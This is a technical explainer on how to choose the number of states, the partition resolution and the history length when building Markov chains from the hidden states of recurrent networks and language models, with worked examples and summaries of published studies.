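# How Many States? Choosing the Granularity of Markov Models of Neural Network Hidden States

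## From hidden vectors to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. A small chain can be drawn on a page, and software can use it to compute how likely an event is. Neither can be done with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of trained numbers. Some researchers therefore build a Markov chain that imitates a network and study the chain instead. They mostly do this for networks that process sequences, such as sentences or recorded speech, because these networks pass through one internal state after another.

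*DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used such chains to detect inputs that an attacker had slightly altered to fool a speech recogniser or an image classifier. *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025) used one to separate harmful prompts to a language model from safe ones. Anyone who builds such a chain has to choose the number of states, which the procedure below does not specify.

### What a hidden state is

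A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes in a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, write the update as

sₜ = f(U xₜ + W sₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the current input (a word turned into numbers, say), sₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, U and W are matrices of trained weights, and f is a nonlinear function such as tanh. A further matrix turns sₜ into the output. The networks in their experiments had hidden states of 512 numbers.

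Large language models pass each token, a word or piece of a word, through a stack of layers called decoder blocks, and every block outputs a vector for that token. Analysts treat these vectors as the hidden state. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama-7b has 32 blocks, each with a 4,096-dimensional output, or 131,072 numbers per token. Wei and colleagues use only the middle layer, reasoning that early layers hold low-level features and that the outcome (refuse or answer) may already be settled in late layers.

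In a language model, the vector at a single token leaves out part of what shapes the next step, because later tokens also draw directly on the vectors of earlier ones. An RNN's current hidden state, by contrast, determines everything that follows when combined with the future inputs.

Work on RNNs has long relied on the assumption that hidden vectors fall into groups, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the clustering hypothesis. It says that when a network is trained on a regular language, meaning a set of strings that some finite-state machine can recognise, its hidden vectors form well-formed groups that correspond to the states of the smallest such machine. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) found partial support for this in experiments. K-means, a common clustering method,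 recovered the machine's states perfectly in 58% of cases when given a large number of clusters. But some clusters straddled the boundary between two states, and the results depended heavily on the clustering method and its settings. These networks also had a true set of states to recover, whereas no such set is known for a language model trained on ordinary text.

### The extraction procedure

The analyst first runs a set of inputs, often the training data, through the network and saves the hidden vector at every step. The sequence of vectors from one input is called a trace.

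The next step is dimension reduction, usually by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few coordinates and drops the rest. This can discard useful information, because a direction with little variation can still matter for what the network does. Wei and colleagues, who reduce 4,096 dimensions to 8, lower this risk by running PCA on a collection of safe and harmful examples, where much of the variation should concern safety. Dong and colleagues skip dimension reduction and cluster the full vectors.

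The analyst then divides the space into cells, each of which becomes one abstract state. There are three usual ways to do it:

- A grid cuts each retained axis into m equal intervals between its lowest and highest observed values. With d axes this gives mᵈ cells. Three axes with five intervals each, a setting that Du and colleagues use to illustrate the method, make 125 cells; eight axes would make 390,625.
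- K-means needs the number of clusters, K, in advance. It places K centres so that the squared distances from vectors to their centres are small, and each vector joins its nearest centre.
- A Gaussian mixture fits K bell-shaped clouds to the vectors. Each vector then joins the cloud most likely to have produced it.

A grid's cells don't depend on where the vectors lie between the extremes, so many may be empty. The two clustering methods place cells where the vectors are.

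Once the cells exist, the analyst replaces every vector by the name of its cell, which turns each trace into a string of states. Counting finishes the job. If c(i, j) is the number of moves from state i to state j, and c(i) is the number of moves out of i to anywhere, the transition probability is

P(i, j) = c(i, j) / c(i)

Dong and colleagues do this last step differently. They arrange the abstract traces in a prefix tree and merge branches that continue in similar ways. One cluster can then become several states of the final model if the network's behavior after that cluster depends on what came before it.

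### A trace worked by hand

Suppose that PCA has left a single number per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that one input gives the trace 0.21, 0.34, 0.83, 0.12, 0.91, 0.72, 0.25, 0.41, 0.64, 0.30. Cut the scale at 0.5 and call the lower half A and the upper half B. The trace becomes

A A B A B B A A B A

which contains nine transitions.

| From | To A | To B | Row total | P(to A) | P(to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
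| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last two columns are the whole Markov chain. They are estimated from very few observations, so small changes, including changes to the fitting procedure, can shift them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains to the logs of LLM agents, programs in which a language model plans, calls tools and reads the results. It clusters descriptions of the agent's steps instead of hidden vectors. It counts moves the same way but adds one to every count before dividing. This adjustment, called Laplace smoothing, keeps a possible move from getting probability zero merely because the sample missed it. In the table above, it would raise the probability of staying in B from 0.25 to 2/6, or 0.33.

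### Discrete-time Markov chains and hidden Markov models

The object in the table is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) gives the full definition, which has a finite set of states, a table of transition probabilities in which every row sums to 1, an initial state, and labels marking which facts hold in each state (for example, "harmful" or "finished"). Authors often omit the parts they do not need, as Wei and colleagues do with the initial state.

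The chain is Markov because the next state depends only on the current one. It therefore allows sequences that never occurred. For example, the trace above never stays in B for three steps in a row, but a chain that starts in B has a probability of 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, of staying there for two more steps. Du and colleagues regard this as a useful generalisation from the observed traces, but that depends on whether the network could also produce such sequences.

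A hidden Markov model (HMM) also has states and transition probabilities, but an observer sees only the symbols that each state emits with fixed probabilities, not the states themselves. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) lists the three components of an HMM as an initial state distribution, state transitions and emission probabilities. The states of an HMM are not the hidden states of the network. Song and colleagues first build abstract states as described above, then treat them as the visible symbols emitted by a further set of unseen states. Transitions between unseen states cannot be counted directly, so Song and colleagues use the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating how often each transition took place, given the current probabilities, and recomputing the probabilities from those estimates. The analyst must now choose both the number of symbols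 and the number of unseen states.

### What a model checker computes

Probabilistic model checking verifies systems that involve chance. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces it back to the 1980s, when the main aim was to prove randomised algorithms correct. The best-known software, PRISM and Storm, takes a model and a property as input. For a DTMC, the property is usually a formula in PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability of reaching an error state within ten steps is below 0.01". The software returns the probability, or a yes or no if the formula contains a threshold.

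Reachability is the basic question: starting here, how likely is the chain ever to arrive there? Take three states, W (working), S (success) and F (failure), where a run that enters S or F stays there. Suppose that the traces contain ten departures from W, of which five lead back to W, four to S and one to F. Let x be the probability of ever reaching F from W. One step from W leads to F with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.5 it leads back to W, where the chance is x again. So

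x = 0.1 + 0.5x

and x = 0.2. With a limit of two steps the answer is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.15. Had one of the four successes been a failure instead, x would be 0.4, so a single observation can double the answer.

A larger chain has one such equation for each state. Lecture slides from PRISM include an example of a chain that simulates a fair six-sided die with coin tosses. Solving three equations in three unknowns gives the probability of eventually throwing a six as 1/6, the correct value for a fair die.

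Dong and colleagues apply the same calculation to a network that classifies film reviews. They follow a review's abstract trace through the extracted model to the state where it ends, then compute the probability of reaching each label from there. In one example, the probabilities were 0.8463 for "positive" and 0.1537 for "negative", so the extracted model predicted "positive". Such figures are correct for the chain but hold for the network only as far as the chain resembles it.

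### Fidelity and accuracy

That resemblance is called fidelity, which is easy to confuse with accuracy. Dong and colleagues measure both. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the extracted model labels correctly. Fidelity is the share that it labels the same way as the network, whether or not that label is correct.

One of their tests shows how much a model's accuracy can differ from its agreement with the RNN. The task was to recognise strings in which the number of 0s and the number of 1s are both even. The RNN had learned it badly and labelled only 74.5% of the test strings correctly. The extracted model was right on 74.9% and agreed with the RNN on 99.3%, whereas a model that got every string right would have agreed with the RNN on only 74.5%. The extracted model is therefore excellent for understanding that RNN, including its mistakes.

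Agreement on labels is a fairly lenient test, though, because the extracted model in these experiments works from the network's own trace, not from the raw text. High agreement therefore shows that the clusters kept the information that decides the label, but it shows little about the steps in between.

The analyst can test those steps by computing the likelihood of a new trace, which is the product of the probabilities that the chain assigns to its moves. For A B A A, the two-state chain above gives 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.18. Perplexity, one of the quality measures that Song and colleagues collect, converts this likelihood to a per-step measure. Here it is about 1.8, equivalent to a choice among 1.8 equally likely next states at each step.

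Fidelity can also mean that a probability computed from the chain is close to the frequency observed in traces. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests this by fitting chains on half of the traces from seven simulated agent frameworks, computing the probability of success within each number of steps, and comparing the resulting curves with the other half. The largest gap was 0.053, which is a good fit, but the traces came from controlled simulations. The paper leaves raw logs from standard agent benchmarks to future work.

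A chain can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it may predict every label correctly but get the number of steps in a run wrong. Detection scores measure how useful the chain is as an alarm, not how closely it follows the language model. Wei and colleagues report an average ROC AUC of 0.975 for prompts, meaning that a random safe prompt scores higher than a random harmful one about 97.5% of the time.

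### Three settings without obvious values

The granularity of a chain depends on three settings. The first is the number of abstract states, K. The second is the resolution of the partition, which is how many dimensions PCA keeps and how finely the analyst divides them. With k-means the analyst sets K directly, whereas with a grid K follows from the resolution. The third is the history length, r, which is the number of recent steps that a state represents. All the chains above have r = 1. Song and colleagues also slide a window over the trace, so one state can cover several consecutive vectors.

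Published choices differ widely. Wei and colleagues use 8 to 64 states, with a default of 32, and say that LUNA needs anywhere from hundreds to millions. Dong and colleagues start with two clusters and add one at a time until the model reaches the fidelity the user requested. They point out that a separate cluster for every vector would be perfectly accurate but hardly interpretable. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* picks the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score doesn't account for how the system moves between points.

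Transition counts can be turned into a chain with any of several numbers of states, but the counts alone don't determine which number to choose. In the worked example, dividing the scale into three equal parts instead of two gives another valid chain from the same nine transitions, with three observations behind each row instead of four or five. If each of the ten values gets its own state, every observed transition has probability 1, and the chain reproduces this trace without error but is useless for any other.

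## What changes when the partition gets finer

A chain extracted from hidden vectors can misrepresent the network for two reasons. The cells may be so large that one abstract state contains vectors that lead to different network behavior. This is approximation error, and it would remain even with unlimited traces. The transition probabilities may also be inaccurate because the analyst estimated them from a limited number of transitions, which is estimation error.

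Smaller cells usually reduce approximation error, because the vectors in each cell are more alike. They increase estimation error, because the same n transitions are spread over more rows of the transition table. Approximation error can also rise when k-means is rerun with one more cluster. This moves all the boundaries, so the new cells are not subdivisions of the old ones, and some may mix vectors that used to be in separate cells.

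### Lumpability

Merging the vectors of a Markov chain into cells produces another Markov chain if the partition is lumpable, meaning that all the vectors in a cell have the same probability of moving to any given other cell. Knowing the network's exact vector within the current cell would then not help predict the next cell.

A small example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that a process moves among three states with these probabilities:

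| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If we merge states 1 and 2 into cell A and call state 3 cell B, the partition is not lumpable, because the chance of moving from A to B is 0.1 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2. Over a long run, the process spends nine times as long in state 1 as in state 2, so the share of steps starting in A that go to B is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

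That figure is a correct average, but the actual chance depends on how long the process has been in A. It is 0.50 on the first step after arrival, 0.18 on the second and 0.11 on the third, then approaches 0.10. A process that has stayed in A for a while is almost certainly in state 1, where it tends to remain. The next cell therefore depends on the past as well as the present cell, which violates the Markov property.

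The merged chain still gives the right average length for a visit to A, about 5.6 steps, but it underestimates how often visits run long. The true probability that a visit is still going on 20 steps after it began is 0.061, whereas the merged chain gives 0.82²⁰, or 0.019. A model checker would therefore report a probability that is too low by a factor of three, and more data would not correct it. Splitting A back into states 1 and 2 would fix the error. Letting each state record several recent steps would also help, because the time already spent in A helps predict how much longer the visit will last.

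Hidden vectors vary continuously, so an analyst can't expect exact lumpability and has to settle for cells whose vectors have similar probabilities of moving to each cell. The cells also have to separate the outcomes the analyst wants to study, such as safe and harmful answers. A single cell containing every vector is always lumpable, but the resulting one-state chain is useless because it can't distinguish these outcomes.

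### Finer grids when the transition law is known

Estimation error does not arise when engineers have equations that give the probability of every possible next state, as they often do. They then divide the continuous space into cells only because a model checker needs a finite chain. *FAUST²* (2014), a program that builds such chains and can export them to PRISM, includes an example about controlling the temperature in two rooms.

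In this setting a finer grid comes with a provable benefit. Suppose that shifting the starting point by a distance δ changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most h × δ, where h is a constant that the equations supply (a Lipschitz constant). If no two points in a cell are more than δ apart, treating them all alike causes an error of at most hδ in one step. These errors can at worst add up, so the probability of staying inside a chosen set of cells for N steps is off by at most

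N × h × δ

Halving the width of the cells halves this bound. With h = 1, ten steps and a scale from 0 to 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires 1,000 cells, each 0.001 wide. In two dimensions, the same guarantee requires about two million cells.

That growth is the main obstacle. In *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and Verification of Stochastic Processes*, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2013) build a grid of uneven resolution step by step to suit the system's dynamics, which they expect to mitigate the growth. They also stress the value of an explicit error bound. Earlier Markov chain approximations were known to approach the original system as the cells shrank, but that result does not give the error of any particular grid. *StocHy* (2019), a later tool, includes a version of the procedure that computes an error for each cell, splits the cells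 with the largest errors, and repeats until the overall error reaches a target.

The only drawback of a finer grid here is the extra computation. This is not true of hidden vectors, because the analyst has to estimate their transition probabilities by counting, even with access to the network's weights. An RNN's update equation gives the next hidden state once the next input is known, but no equation gives the probability of the next word in a film review. PCA has also usually discarded part of the vector.

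### What each extra state costs in data

With K states and n observed transitions, each row of the transition table has an average of n/K observations from which to estimate K probabilities. With 100,000 transitions, that is 10,000 observations for 10 probabilities when K is 10, and 100 observations for 1,000 probabilities when K is 1,000.

Log loss measures the damage. The log loss of a transition is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the chain assigned to it, measured in nats, and its average is the logarithm of the perplexity. Estimated probabilities give a higher average loss on new data than the true ones would. The size of this excess can be derived in three steps.

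1. Take row i, with nᵢ observations. Let pⱼ be the true probability of moving to state j and eⱼ the error in its estimate. For small errors, the expected excess loss in this row is about the sum over j of eⱼ²/(2pⱼ). Terms in eⱼ alone cancel, because the true and the estimated probabilities both sum to 1.
2. The expected squared error of a frequency computed from nᵢ independent draws is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nᵢ. Substituting this gives the sum of (1 − pⱼ)/(2nᵢ), which equals (K − 1)/(2nᵢ).
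3. About nᵢ/n of all transitions start in row i. Weighting the row by this share cancels nᵢ and leaves (K − 1)/(2n). Adding up K rows gives

expected excess log loss ≈ K(K − 1)/(2n) nats per transition

The numerator, K(K − 1), is the number of probabilities to estimate, since the last entry in each row follows from the others. Doubling the number of states therefore roughly quadruples the estimation error, while doubling the data only halves it. With 100,000 transitions, the error is about 0.005 nats for 32 states, which raises perplexity by half a percent, and 0.05 nats for 100 states, which raises it by about 5%.

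The formula assumes that every possible transition occurs many times in the data, which is false with 1,000 states and 100,000 observed transitions. Some possible transitions will then never be observed. A chain that gives them probability zero has infinite loss when one occurs, so smoothing is necessary. But the formula is too pessimistic if most transitions are impossible, because a state with only five possible successors has four free probabilities to estimate, however large K is.

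### A toy case

Finding the best K also requires knowing how fast approximation error falls as K grows. This example assumes that the error is 1/K nats, for illustration only, since nothing known about neural networks supports this particular formula. It also assumes that both errors can be put on one scale, which takes care in practice because a chain with more cells has to predict a more specific next state.

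The total error is then about 1/K + K²/(2n). Its slope with respect to K is −1/K² + K/n, which is zero when K³ = n. The best number of states is the cube root of the number of transitions, or about 46 for 100,000 transitions and 100 for a million.

| States K | Approximation error (assumed) | Estimation error, n = 100,000 | Total, n = 100,000 | Total, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.0005 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
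| 20 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| 46 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.199 | 0.204 | 0.025 |

Ten times as much data justifies only about twice as many states. The table also shows that, with the smaller sample, going from 46 states to 200 makes the total error six times as large, even though the approximation error keeps falling.

The numbers 46 and 100 depend on the assumed approximation error. If the error were 10/K, the best K for 100,000 transitions would be 100, and if it were 1/K², the best K would be about 21. The shape of the curve carries over to real networks. As long as approximation error falls as K grows and the counts have to fill a full transition table, adding states beyond some point makes the chain worse.

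### Grids and clusters

K alone does not settle how good a partition is, because the same number of cells can lie in very different places. A grid spreads its mᵈ cells evenly over the range of the data. Du and colleagues built 13 such grids for each of four networks in *DeepStellar* and counted how many cells the training data visited. For one speech recogniser, which they ran on 193,284 recordings, some of the results were:

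| Axes d | Intervals m | Cells mᵈ | Cells visited | Share visited | Distinct transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 595 | 60% | 13,643 |
| 3 | 80 | 512,000 | 183,724 | 36% | 18,408,782 |
| 6 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 65,550 | 6.6% | 2,567,944 |
| 6 | 20 | 64,000,000 | 1,373,236 | 2.1% | 23,057,145 |
| 6 | 40 | 4,096,000,000 | 15,804,002 | 0.4% | 38,324,511 |

Empty cells do little harm, since software can store only the visited ones. The problem is that visited cells in the finest grid have an average of only 2.4 distinct outgoing transitions, compared with 23 in the coarsest grid shown. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the same finest setting produced 194,765 states and 213,978 distinct transitions, or 1.1 per state. Most of those states can have only one recorded successor, to which the chain gives probability 1. This is close to the extreme case in which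 every observed vector has its own state.

*DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) had earlier used the same kind of grid for a Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities depend on the current input as well as the current state. Such a model needs a separate row for each combination of state and input, so each row has even fewer counts.

A grid is easy to adjust and takes little computation, since assigning a vector to a cell only requires checking which interval it falls into on each axis. Du and colleagues chose intervals because, they argued, k-means scales poorly to the very large sets of vectors that real speech and language systems produce.

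Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) chose Gaussian mixtures over a grid for *DeepSeer*, an RNN debugging tool they tested in a user study. The number of grid states, mᵈ, soon becomes too large to display, and a new input may produce a vector outside the grid's range, where no state exists. A mixture assigns every vector to one of its Gaussians, however far away it is. The resulting models agreed with the original networks' predictions on 99%, 97% and 85% of test inputs in three language tasks.

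Whether the second property is an advantage depends on the purpose. Explaining every prediction requires a state for every vector. But someone looking for unusual inputs may want to know when a vector lies outside anything seen in training, and a mixture hides this by putting the vector into the nearest familiar state. Du and colleagues look for defects in the unvisited cells around the training data, and one of their coverage measures counts how many of these cells a set of tests reaches.

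Because clusters follow the data, they generally give each row of the transition matrix a more useful number of observations than a grid does. But lumpability requires all vectors in a cluster to have the same probabilities of moving to each cluster. K-means and Gaussian mixtures don't ensure this, because they group vectors by position and nearby vectors can lead to different outcomes. They can also separate distant vectors that behave alike, or split a dense region into several clusters with the same transition probabilities. Splitting a dense region this way adds estimation error without reducing approximation error.

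### Splitting only where behaviour differs

An analyst can avoid this waste by looking at behaviour before deciding where to split. *Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) does this for the robustness of RNNs to changes in single words. It replaces a word with its synonyms and records how often the network gives each output. The resulting model is a Markov decision process that stores the average of these output probabilities for each combination of abstract state and word group, so it can estimate the robustness of a new sentence without repeating the replacements.

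The procedure starts with all hidden vectors in a single abstract state and then refines it:

1. For each abstract state and word group, compare the stored average with the values measured at the individual vectors.
2. If the mean squared difference exceeds a threshold, divide the measured values into two groups with k-means.
3. Train a classifier to draw a boundary between the corresponding hidden vectors, and split the state along that boundary.
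4. Rebuild the model and repeat until no state exceeds the threshold.

In their worked example, an abstract state holds three vectors. After word replacements, the network gives the output 1 with probability 2/3 at two of the vectors and 1/3 at the third. The average is 5/9, and the mean squared difference from the average, summed over both outputs, is 4/81 (0.049). This is above the chosen threshold of 1/27 (0.037), so the procedure puts the third vector in a state of its own.

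The result has uneven resolution, with small cells where robustness varies and large ones where it doesn't. Du and colleagues prove that a refinement step never increases the mean squared error on the data used to build the model. This resembles the guarantee for grids with a known transition law, but it covers only the sample. On new data, they also counted how many transitions were missing from the model altogether. These are their results for three networks, at the strictest and the loosest threshold they report:

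| Task | Threshold | States | Squared error on test data | Test transitions missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 0.3 | 1,158 | 0.04 | 45.3% |
| News titles | 1.0 | 447 | 0.07 | 33.3% |
| Toxic comments | 0.3 | 3,577 | 0.01 | 13.7% |
| Toxic comments | 1.0 | 973 | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| Film reviews | 0.3 | 13,494 | 0.02 | 25.2% |
| Film reviews | 1.0 | 3,541 | 0.03 | 16.8% |

With more states, the model's robustness estimates on test data were equally good or better, but a larger share of transitions was missing from the model. The missing shares are high partly because the model distinguishes transitions by synonym group as well as by state, and there are 3,572 synonym groups.

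They also compared their method with one that divided the vectors at random before fitting the boundary. For film reviews at the strict threshold, random splitting needed 67,162 states instead of 13,494, had a test error of 0.06 instead of 0.02, and missed 49.9% of transitions instead of 25.2%. This is good evidence that the placement of the cells can matter more than their number, but it only concerns robustness to synonyms. Vectors that are equally robust can still have different chances of moving to each of the other states, so the refined partition can still be far from lumpable.

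### Clusters checked against known automata

*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, the 2023 study of the clustering hypothesis, used 59 regular languages whose smallest automata have at most 12 states. The researchers trained several kinds of RNN on 50,000 random strings per language, kept the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy, and clustered about 10,000 hidden vectors from each. They ran the automaton alongside the network to get the true state for every vector.

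They scored each clustering by its ambiguity, a normalised entropy. It is 0 if every cluster contains vectors from only one automaton state and 1 if every cluster is an even mixture of all of them. For k-means they set the number of clusters relative to S, the true number of states:

| Clusters | Mean ambiguity, weighted by cluster size | Networks with a perfect clustering |
|---|---|---|
| S − 1 | 0.428 | 42 (3%) |
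| S | 0.395 | 49 (4%) |
| S + 1 | 0.356 | 68 (5%) |
| 2S | 0.200 | 209 (15%) |
| 4S | 0.068 | 432 (32%) |
| 6S | 0.032 | 629 (47%) |
| 8S | 0.018 | 783 (58%) |

K-means almost never worked when the number of clusters was set to the true number of states, probably because one automaton state corresponds to several separate groups of hidden-state vectors. In an RNN built by hand to follow an automaton, the vectors form one group for each combination of state and input symbol, and trained networks seem to learn a similar redundancy. So even an analyst who knew the true number of states would do better to start with several times as many clusters.

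The extra states can be removed afterwards. When a clustering was perfect, the researchers extracted an automaton with too many states, and standard minimisation reduced it to the true one. The positions of the vectors contained the information needed to separate the states, but distance alone was a poor guide to it. Logistic regression, which was fitted using the true states, separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks with one region per state.

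More clusters are not always better, as another method in the study shows. Mean shift finds dense regions and takes a search radius as input instead of a number of clusters. At its smallest radius, it produced perfect clusterings for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, beating even logistic regression. But it found 391 clusters on average, and up to 1,448, among only about 2,500 vectors. The researchers point out that clusters that hardly group anything are bound to be unambiguous.

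The improvement in ambiguity from S to 8S is evidence only about approximation error. The study computed ambiguity on the same vectors that it clustered, so the measure includes no penalty for estimation error. The automata also move deterministically once the input symbol is known, so there were no transition probabilities to estimate. Despite the better average, some networks still failed at 8S, where the worst had an ambiguity of 0.67.

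### Choosing among partitions with limited data

An analyst who starts with a fine partition and merges cells later needs a rule for when to merge, and a statistical test can supply one. Suppose a coarse cell consists of two finer cells, each with 20 recorded exits. If 8 exits from one and 12 from the other lead to state B, the estimated probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The standard error of the difference is about 0.16, so the gap of 0.2 could easily be chance, and there is no good reason in the data to keep the cells separate. They may still differ, but the sample is too small to tell. With 200 exits each and the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 0.05. The gap is then four times the standard error, which justifies keeping the cells separate.

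*Abstraction Selection in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) addresses a related problem. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program estimates how its actions change the state of its surroundings and what rewards follow, then uses the estimates to plan. Grouping similar states makes the estimates more reliable when data are scarce, but a grouping that is too coarse leads to bad plans. The paper's method uses hypothesis tests to choose a grouping, balancing the higher estimation error of fine groupings against the higher approximation error of coarse ones.

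Earlier methods had guarantees only under strong assumptions about the environment or in the limit of infinite data. Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite samples, under assumptions about the set of candidate groupings. They bound the loss from planning with the selected grouping. The bound depends on the quality of the best candidate and grows only polynomially with the planning horizon, the number of steps the program looks ahead. The analyst doesn't have to know in advance which candidate is best.

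The guarantee does not apply directly to chains extracted from neural networks. It bounds the reward lost through poor decisions, but a chain of hidden states has no actions or rewards, so a similar result would have to bound something else, such as the error in a reachability probability. The guarantee is also relative to the candidate partitions. If they all merge vectors that lead to different outcomes, even the best will give a poor chain.

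## How much history a state should carry

In the three-state example above, merging states 1 and 2 into cell A hid which of the two the process was in. Clustering the hidden vectors of a neural network has the same effect. Even if the full hidden vector fixes the probabilities for the next step, an analyst who keeps only the name of its cluster discards the vector's position within the cluster. Earlier clusters in the trace can restore part of that information, so an analyst can let each state record the last r cells instead of only the latest one. In the example, this quickly corrects the probability that a visit to A is still going on 20 steps after it began:

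| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| One cell of history (r = 1) | 0.019 |
| Two cells (r = 2) | 0.055 |
| Three cells (r = 3) | 0.060 |
| True process | 0.061 |

With r = 2, the model has separate states for a fresh arrival in A (B, then A) and a longer stay (A, then A). Its probability of leaving A is 0.50 after a fresh arrival and 0.11 during a longer stay, while the first-order model uses 0.18 for both.

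### Cell size and history

How much history a trace needs depends on how coarse the cells are. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, describe a very simple recurrent model, the fractal prediction machine, in which the connection is easy to see. For an input of 0s and 1s, one version of it has a single hidden number that starts at 0.5 and follows the rule

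sₜ = ½ sₜ₋₁ + ½ xₜ

The hidden number lies in the upper half of the scale if the latest input is 1 and in the lower half if it is 0, whatever came earlier. Two equal cells therefore identify the last input, four identify the last two, and eight identify the last three. Splitting each cell in half adds one step of history, so two cells with r = 3 give exactly the same information as eight cells with r = 1.

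Larger networks behave similarly if every update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two hidden vectors to at most ρ times its previous value, where ρ < 1. Two input sequences that share their last L symbols then lead to vectors at most ρᴸ × D apart, where D is the diameter of the hidden space. Small cells in crowded regions tend to contain histories with a long common ending, while a large cell mixes histories that share only their last symbol or two.

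Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén prove that a model with a finite memory can approximate the outputs of such a network to any precision ε. The memory it needs is

L = log(ε / (κD)) / log ρ

where κ limits how fast the output can change as the hidden vector moves. Take 16 hidden units with values between 0 and 1, so that D is 4, and let κ = 1 and ε = 0.01. Nine steps are then enough if ρ is 0.5, but 57 are needed if ρ is 0.9.

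Networks initialized with small random weights start as contractions. Training can change this, and then a fixed number of past steps may not be enough, however large the number. Coarser cells do not always require more history, because a lumpable partition needs only the current cell, however coarse it is.

### Order-r chains and their cost

In a chain of order r, the probabilities for the next state depend on the last r states. The transition table has one row for each sequence of r states, which makes Kʳ rows. Each row has K − 1 free probabilities, so the total is

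Kʳ(K − 1)

| Order r | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 900 | 990,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 99,000,000 |

With r steps of history, the model has Kʳ rows instead of K, so the estimate of excess log loss from the previous section becomes Kʳ(K − 1)/(2n). With 10 states and 100,000 transitions, this is 0.0005 nats for r = 1, 0.0045 for r = 2, 0.045 for r = 3 and 0.45 for r = 4. An excess of 0.45 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.6. With 100 states and the same number of transitions, the formula already fails at r = 2, since each of the 10,000 rows has an average of ten observations from which to estimate 100 probabilities. At r = 3 there are ten times as many rows as observations.

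The ten-step trace from the first section shows the same thing on a small scale. For r = 2, it supplies eight observations for four rows. The pair A A has a successor in only two places, and it is B both times, so the unsmoothed chain assigns zero probability to three As in a row based on two cases.

With a fixed amount of data, a model with more states can therefore carry less history. A model has roughly 9,000 to 10,000 parameters with 100 states and one step of history, 21 states and two steps, or 10 states and three. Real traces usually contain only a fraction of the possible combinations of states, so longer histories need fewer parameters than the full count suggests, but an analyst can't know in advance which combinations are impossible. AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for its parameters, are one way to choose r.

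An order-r chain needs no special software, because treating each sequence of r cells as one state gives an ordinary DTMC. Each state in it has at most K successors. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) mentions this construction but rejects it for long-range dependencies, because the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the history.

### A language model as an exact chain

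Taking the same construction to its limit gives a chain with no approximation error. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a context window that limits how many tokens it reads, so it has finitely many possible contexts. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) makes each of these contexts a state. Generating a token moves the chain to the context with that token appended, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The transition probabilities are the model's own next-token probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them by counting. The construction works for any architecture that generates text token by token in this way.

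A model with V tokens and a window of length L has V + V² + … + Vᴸ states. For two tokens and a window of three, that is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model on 40 binary digits in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even. They ran it on the possible contexts to fill in the 14-by-14 table. The six states with fewer than three digits occur only at the start, and the chain then stays among the other eight.

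They also measured how many steps this chain takes to settle into its long-run distribution, after which the starting context no longer matters. This number depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. The chain settled after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but had not settled after a million at temperature 0.2.

For GPT-3, the corresponding table has about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries, while the training data has 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. No software could store such a chain, and almost none of its states would ever occur twice. It is still a useful reference point, because clustering the model's hidden vectors merges states of this exact chain. The model computes each vector from the context, so each cluster corresponds to a set of contexts. The clustered model needs extra history where those contexts lead to different continuations.

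### The Chapman-Kolmogorov check

An analyst can test whether one step of history is enough without fitting a higher-order chain. If the traces are first-order Markov, the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation gives the probability of being in state j exactly k steps after state i as the (i, j) entry of Pᵏ, the kth power of the transition matrix P. The analyst can also estimate this probability directly from the traces, as the fraction of visits to i that are followed k steps later by j. The two values should agree apart from sampling error.

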